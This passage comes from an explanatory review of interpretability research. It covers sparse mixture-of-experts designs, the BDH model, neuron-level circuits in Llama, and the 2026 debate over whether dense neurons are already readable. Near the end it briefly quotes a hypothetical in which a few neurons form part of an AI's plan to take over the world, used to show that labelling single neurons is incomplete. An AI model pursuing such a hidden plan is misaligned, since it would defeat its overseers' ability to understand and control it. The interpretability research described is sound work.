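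Results from two other studies are more encouraging. In 2025, Chaudhari and colleagues examined superposition in small artificial mixtures of experts and found that features became more monosemantic as the share of active experts fell, which is something like what Elhage and colleagues had expected. The same year, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues introduced MoE-X in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*. They treat a mixture of experts as one very wide sparse layer, design each expert so that most of its neurons tend to stay inactive, and route tokens to the experts where the fewest neurons are likely to fire. On chess and ordinary text, they report performance comparable to dense models and features that were easier to interpret than those of sparse autoencoders.

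These findings conflict less than they seem to. Chaudhari and colleagues used toy models, and MoE-X makes both its neurons and its experts sparse, so its success can't be attributed to routing alone. Neither result shows that the neurons in a commercial mixture of experts are easy to interpret. MoE-X does suggest a way around the Sparse Transformer's main computational burden, since a router can rule out most neurons before the model computes them. Draye and colleagues describe MoE-X as a natural complement to sparse attention.

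### The Dragon Hatchling

In *The Dragon Hatchling*, Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025) describe BDH, a language model from the company Pathway that they claim is brain-like, competitive and interpretable.

BDH has many neurons with few weights each. A version with 25 million weights has 32,768 neurons, which communicate through a shared list of 256 numbers. One matrix compresses the neurons' activity into this list, and two others expand the list again. A ReLU after each expansion keeps the activity positive or zero. In a typical training run, only about 5% of the neurons end up active, even though no penalty or TopK rule enforces sparsity.

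The model's memory consists of temporary connections between neurons, which Kosowski and colleagues call synapses. These change by the Hebbian rule. If one neuron has an activity of 0.5 and a second then has an activity of 0.4, the connection from the first to the second grows by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. When the first neuron fires again later in the text, more of its signal reaches the second. These connections serve the same purpose as attention in a transformer, and they set no fixed limit on the length of the text. The trained weights stay the same while the model processes the text.

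#### Is it like a brain?

Kosowski and colleagues present BDH in two forms. One is a network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons that interact only through their connections. The other, used in all the experiments, consists of matrix operations that suit a GPU. The two are mathematically equivalent only without layer normalisation, and the researchers say that models generally don't train without it. The trained model is therefore closely related to the brain-like network but not identical to it. The researchers also trained its permanent weights by backpropagation, the standard method for artificial networks, so it resembles Hebbian learning only in how it processes text.

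They looked for brain-like wiring in five trained models with 24 million weights. Most of the connection matrices had more very strong connections than chance would produce. In one matrix they analysed in detail, the strong connections formed clusters, and a few neurons had far more connections than the rest. Many natural networks, including the World Wide Web, share these properties, so they are weak evidence that the models resemble the brain in particular. Neither property was built in by hand, which counts in the design's favour.

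Kosowski and colleagues go further and conclude that Hebbian learning is plausibly necessary for reasoning in the brain, and sufficient together with neural circuits. A working language model can show that such a mechanism can support language, but not that the brain uses it, let alone needs it. Transformers can model language without such a mechanism.

#### Does it perform as well?

BDH matched GPT-2-style transformers on language and translation tasks at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion weights, with the same training data. In the translation tests, the version that matched the transformer at every size had extra gating. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and a billion weights is small by current standards, so these results show that the design works, but not that it rivals the best models.

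BDH also does more computation than an ordinary transformer with the same number of weights. Every layer of BDH uses the same three matrices, so a model with eight layers uses each weight eight times per token, while an ordinary transformer uses most of its weights once. With 25 million weights, BDH needs about 200 million multiplications per token instead of 25 million, before counting attention. Skipping the silent neurons could avoid some of these multiplications, but the simple implementation from Kosowski and colleagues doesn't skip them.

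#### Can people read it?

The interpretability claim rests mainly on the synapses. Kosowski and colleagues report that particular synapses grow stronger whenever the text mentions a particular concept, even in models with fewer than 100 million weights. If this held widely, both the model's neurons and its short-term memory would be readable, which none of the other designs offers.

Clear examples alone do not establish that. Each layer has more than a billion possible pairs among 32,768 neurons, and some of them will track almost any concept by chance. Random samples, such as the 100 neurons behind the Sparse Transformer's AutoInterp score or the weights that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested, give a better idea of how much of a model someone could read. Pathway has since described the design as making a model's internal representations "predictable, controllable, and robust over time".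 That claim goes well beyond the evidence that certain synapses track certain concepts.

Some outside checks of these claims are informal. On the Hugging Face discussion page for *The Dragon Hatchling*, a reader reports successfully adapting the design to images, which doesn't test the language results or the synapses. A reply mentions plans to publish notebooks that would let others repeat the synapse experiments. Alex Knowledge Base's *The Dragon Hatchling*, a set of personal notes, describes the design as worth following but warns that the public code does not reproduce the Sudoku-solving results claimed later.

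## Whether dense networks can be read without added sparsity

In 2026 several researchers re-examined the neurons of ordinary dense models and argued that many are readable without added sparsity. Researchers had used sparse autoencoders, sparse weights and TopK layers to address the complaint that nobody can read these neurons.

### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Arora and colleagues, at Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce, compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of SAE latents. They used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 MLP layers of 14,336 neurons each, and gave it the beginnings of sentences in which the verb must agree with the subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should give "does" a higher score than "do". They measured the difference between the two scores.

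Arora and colleagues got part of their result by tracing circuits through the MLP neurons' own activations. Earlier comparisons had used what an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary. The change made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

They also changed how they ranked neurons by importance. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves an activation in steps from its value on a contrasting sentence ("The athletes that the managers like") to its value on the real one, and averages the slope of the score gap along the way. Ten steps require ten backward passes through the model, whereas a newer method, RelP, requires one. RelP holds the curved parts of the calculation, such as the attention pattern and the S-shaped factor inside SiLU, at their values for that sentence, so that only sums and products remain. A neuron's importance is then the slope multiplied by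 the change in its activation.

Crediting each input with its value times its slope double-counts the product of two inputs. If a gated neuron multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6, the first factor gets 2 × 3 = 6 and the second gets 3 × 2 = 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves both credits so that they add up to 6.

To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues kept the highest-ranked neurons and set the original model's other MLP neurons to their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons was enough to hold the score gap close to the full model's, and ablating only those neurons almost eliminated it. Circuits made of SAE latents from the MLP outputs were no smaller than neuron circuits at the same level of faithfulness.

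This circuit explains one narrow choice. The experiment left attention intact and set the ablated neurons to their average activations, so anything the model does on all the test sentences, such as predicting that a verb comes next, may depend on neurons outside the circuit.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 important neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Lindsey and colleagues had found the same groups in another model with cross-layer transcoders. When Arora and colleagues suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.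 The groups clearly affect the answer, but they contain fewer than a tenth of the important neurons, chosen because their descriptions made sense.

One reason neurons and learned dictionaries give similar circuits may be that they overlap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder latents point in nearly the same directions as single neurons and fire when those neurons do. The other latents varied between training runs but represented many additional interpretable concepts.

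### The cat-and-car neuron

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Nick Cammarata in October 2026, went much further. Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, had helped build the case against neurons by co-writing the 2020 paper that made a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars the standard example of polysemanticity.

The neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape found in both pointed cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face. None of this could be predicted from the description "cats and cars", so "V shape" is the better description.

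Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as one for cars in general instead of several for particular kinds. The superposition hypothesis predicts that unrelated features would share neurons instead.

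Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron was polysemantic.

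The toy models still show that superposition can occur. The dispute is about how often it occurs in large trained networks.

### How many neurons have one job

Cammarata's main estimate counts poles instead of neurons. A pole is one of the two signs of a neuron's activation (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). A gated neuron computes SiLU(g) × u, and u can be negative. If g is 3, the activation is 5.7 when u is 2 and −5.7 when u is −2, so the neuron adds its outgoing direction to the residual stream in the first case and subtracts it in the second.

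Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Counting poles gives a more favorable result than counting whole neurons, because a neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two successes. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, both would have one main job in only 81% of neurons.

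Cammarata gives these percentages without stating how many poles the audits covered, how he chose them or who judged them. He says the result depends on what counts as one thing and how many weak activations one includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He kept the figure because early reviewers wanted a rough number, and he warns against relying on it too heavily.

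News reports often compare the 90% figure with a 2023 result, in which Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The newsletter thezvi points out that the two numbers are not comparable. The table lists both with two other figures.

| Judged by | Model | Test | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic raters, 2022 | Ordinary transformers with 1 to 40 layers | One rule explains 80% of a neuron's strongest activations | about 35% |
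| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Automated explanation of a neuron, by the most generous measure | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neuron has one main meaning | about 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Pole has one main job | about 90% |

The two results for GPT-2 XL come closest to a fair comparison. Hindustan Times reports that the newer result comes from a random sample of 500 neurons, so its sampling error is typically no more than about four percentage points. But both the tools and the standard changed between 2023 and 2026, and nobody has separated their effects. Raters in 2022 had already found far more readable neurons in ordinary models than the automated project did a year later, which suggests that the 1.7% result depended as much on the early tools as on the neurons.

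### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

The objection has force because a determined reader can find a common theme in almost anything. Korznikov and colleagues counted promoting words for body parts after "own" and expressions of time after "upon" as unrelated functions of one dense neuron, but someone else might label that neuron "completes stock phrases". That label would be true but nearly useless, because it doesn't specify which phrases. A description should therefore have to predict when the neuron fires and when it does not.

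*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports tests of this sort on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. Random text makes this test easy, because a description such as "ships" would separate passages about the Titanic from recipes even if the neuron did not respond to other ships. In a harder test, a model used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token, and the simulated activations repaired 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neurons.

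Tigges and colleagues also judge neurons by what they do rather than by what the texts that activate them have in common. They traced which parts of the network drive each neuron and which parts use its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all their effect. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, a more modest position than the essay's title suggests.

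*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) takes a similar approach. A neuron adds a multiple of the same fixed direction to the residual stream whatever makes it fire. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in unrelated text about the Gospel writer. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, but it could still serve unrelated purposes in different texts.

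### How sparse dense models already are

Tigges and colleagues found that strong activations are the most important to the model and the easiest to describe. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts for each token and set the rest to zero, the loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss was originally 2, perplexity would rise from 7.4 to 7.8. Particular abilities can be damaged more than the average loss indicates, as happened in pruned models that lost most of their mathematical skill.

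The figure also understates how many neurons dense models need. inneratom-ai points out that the experiment left one expert, which runs for every token, untouched. With that expert included, the model had kept about 18% of its active neurons. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 models need per token to stay within the same 2.9%. The smallest dense Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%. Because the largest has 36 times as many neurons, the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. Larger models therefore need a smaller share of their neurons, but explaining a single prediction involves more neurons.

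The router may also make experts' neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron in an expert that receives mostly computer code can look like a code detector even if it would respond to many other inputs. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens in two mixtures of experts with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

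### What this would change for sparse methods

If Cammarata is right, researchers can study the models people use without first training a dictionary or a sparse model. Some applications may not need a complete set of labels. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

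Sparsity would still matter, because it may be why these neurons are readable. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs and mixtures of experts improved models and, as a side effect, made them sparser. If so, dense training already produces much of the activation sparsity that TopK imposes, and only the extra constraint is unnecessary.

The evidence so far fits a weaker version of the claim, that strong activations in large models are mostly readable and the rest are not. Theory gives some reason to expect this. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) reports a proof that, when the properties of the data are sparse and activations cannot be negative, the best code gives each property its own neuron if there are enough neurons. When there are too few, the best code spreads properties across them. That could be why the neurons in the narrow dense model of Korznikov and colleagues scored poorly on AutoInterp.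 The neuron descriptions also came from GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak model, so better tools might have raised the score.

In that case, a mild form of added sparsity could be worthwhile. Developers could fine-tune a model to work with only its strongest activations, so that the readable part became the whole computation. Dictionaries would still be useful for the neurons that are hard to describe. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, and 3% of those would be 60,000.

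If careful tests show that neurons described as having "one main job" often have unrelated uses too, the case for dictionaries and sparse training will be as strong as before. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90% claim. A negative result would not undermine the circuits of Arora and colleagues, who chose the neurons by their effect on the model rather than their labels. It also would not solve the separate problems of sparse autoencoders, whose latents change with dictionary size and random initialization.

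### Following the connections

Labels for single neurons don't explain how the neurons work together. Nanda worries that researchers could understand some of what each neuron does without being able to guarantee that their picture is complete. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, combined with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. A million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, and labels alone don't show which pairs matter. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Most neurons could still have readable labels if most of what remains to be understood lies in their connections.

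Arora and colleagues measured the size of this problem for subject-verb agreement in Llama. They started with the 1,000 most important neurons and ranked the connections between them by how much of the answer passed through each. Reproducing just over 80% of the model's preference required about 100,000 connections. Reading them at one minute each would take about 1,700 hours. The quotation circuit in OpenAI's weight-sparse model had nine edges. The counts aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ and an edge in the sparse model is a single weight, while a connection in Llama can include effects that pass through attention. Even so, the gap seems far too large for the difference in tasks to explain.

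All layers of Llama 3.1 8B share the residual stream, so any of the 444,416 neurons in earlier MLP layers can affect a neuron in the last one. Hardly any of these effects are exactly zero, and they remain even if the individual neurons are readable.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their fuller circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better ways to group them. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for such groups across a whole model. Cammarata is more optimistic and expects each explained neuron to narrow the possible explanations of its neighbours, as in a crossword. He calls it highly speculative that this might be most of what interpretability needs.
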